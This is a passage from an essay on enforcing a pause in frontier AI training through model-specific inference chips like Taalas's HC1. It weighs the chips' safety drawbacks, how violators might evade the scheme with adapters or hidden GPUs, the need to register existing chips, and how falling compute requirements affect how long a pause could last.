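Commercial customers have been wary. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* quotes analysts who warn that when the model becomes obsolete, the chip does too. Taalas can switch to a new model by changing two layers of the chip's design, but only for chips that haven't yet left the factory. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen reply in Mint that a pause would make such chips more attractive, since frontier models would no longer change every few months. Their economic argument is persuasive,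 but the chips have a safety drawback. If somebody discovered a dangerous flaw in an approved model, the chips' owners could not replace the weights and might have to scrap the hardware.

There are also technical gaps. The HC1 has some ordinary memory for adapters, small sets of extra numbers that adjust a model's behaviour. A violator could train an adapter on old GPUs and then load it onto thousands of permitted chips, unless the chips accepted only adapters signed by an authority. Less specialised inference-only chips, which can load different models, could also generate the answers for reinforcement learning while a small stock of hidden GPUs updated the weights. Very fast inference also makes it cheaper to get more out of existing models by running them for longer. If those models can already do AI research, they could keep improving algorithms during a pause on training, and whoever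 trained next could use the improvements.

Existing chips are the larger practical problem, because the world would depend on millions of training-capable chips until new inference-only ones could replace them. Governments would have to find and register the vast majority of these older chips, verify that nobody was training with them, and withdraw them as replacements became available. A few could remain in internationally run "scientific preserves" for declared research. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, and that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists.

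Fithian is less worried about small-scale cheating. Training beyond GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and Fithian says that the whole of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A violator would have to pretend throughout that those chips were serving customers. The argument is strong at the beginning of a pause, but like every other proposal, it depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls. A task that needs 100,000 H100s today would still need at least 10,000 after ten years only if the compute required fell by no more than a factor of 1.26 a year. It would stay above 16 only if the factor were no more than 2.4. If the dangerous task needs 10 million H100s today, it would stay above 10,000 for the decade with up to a twofold annual fall. All of these rates are slower than the older estimate of a threefold annual fall. Eichengreen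 and colleagues say that whether a pause could last a decade depends on how fast training efficiency improves. On present estimates, it would last that long only if scarce compute and restrictions on research slowed those gains considerably.
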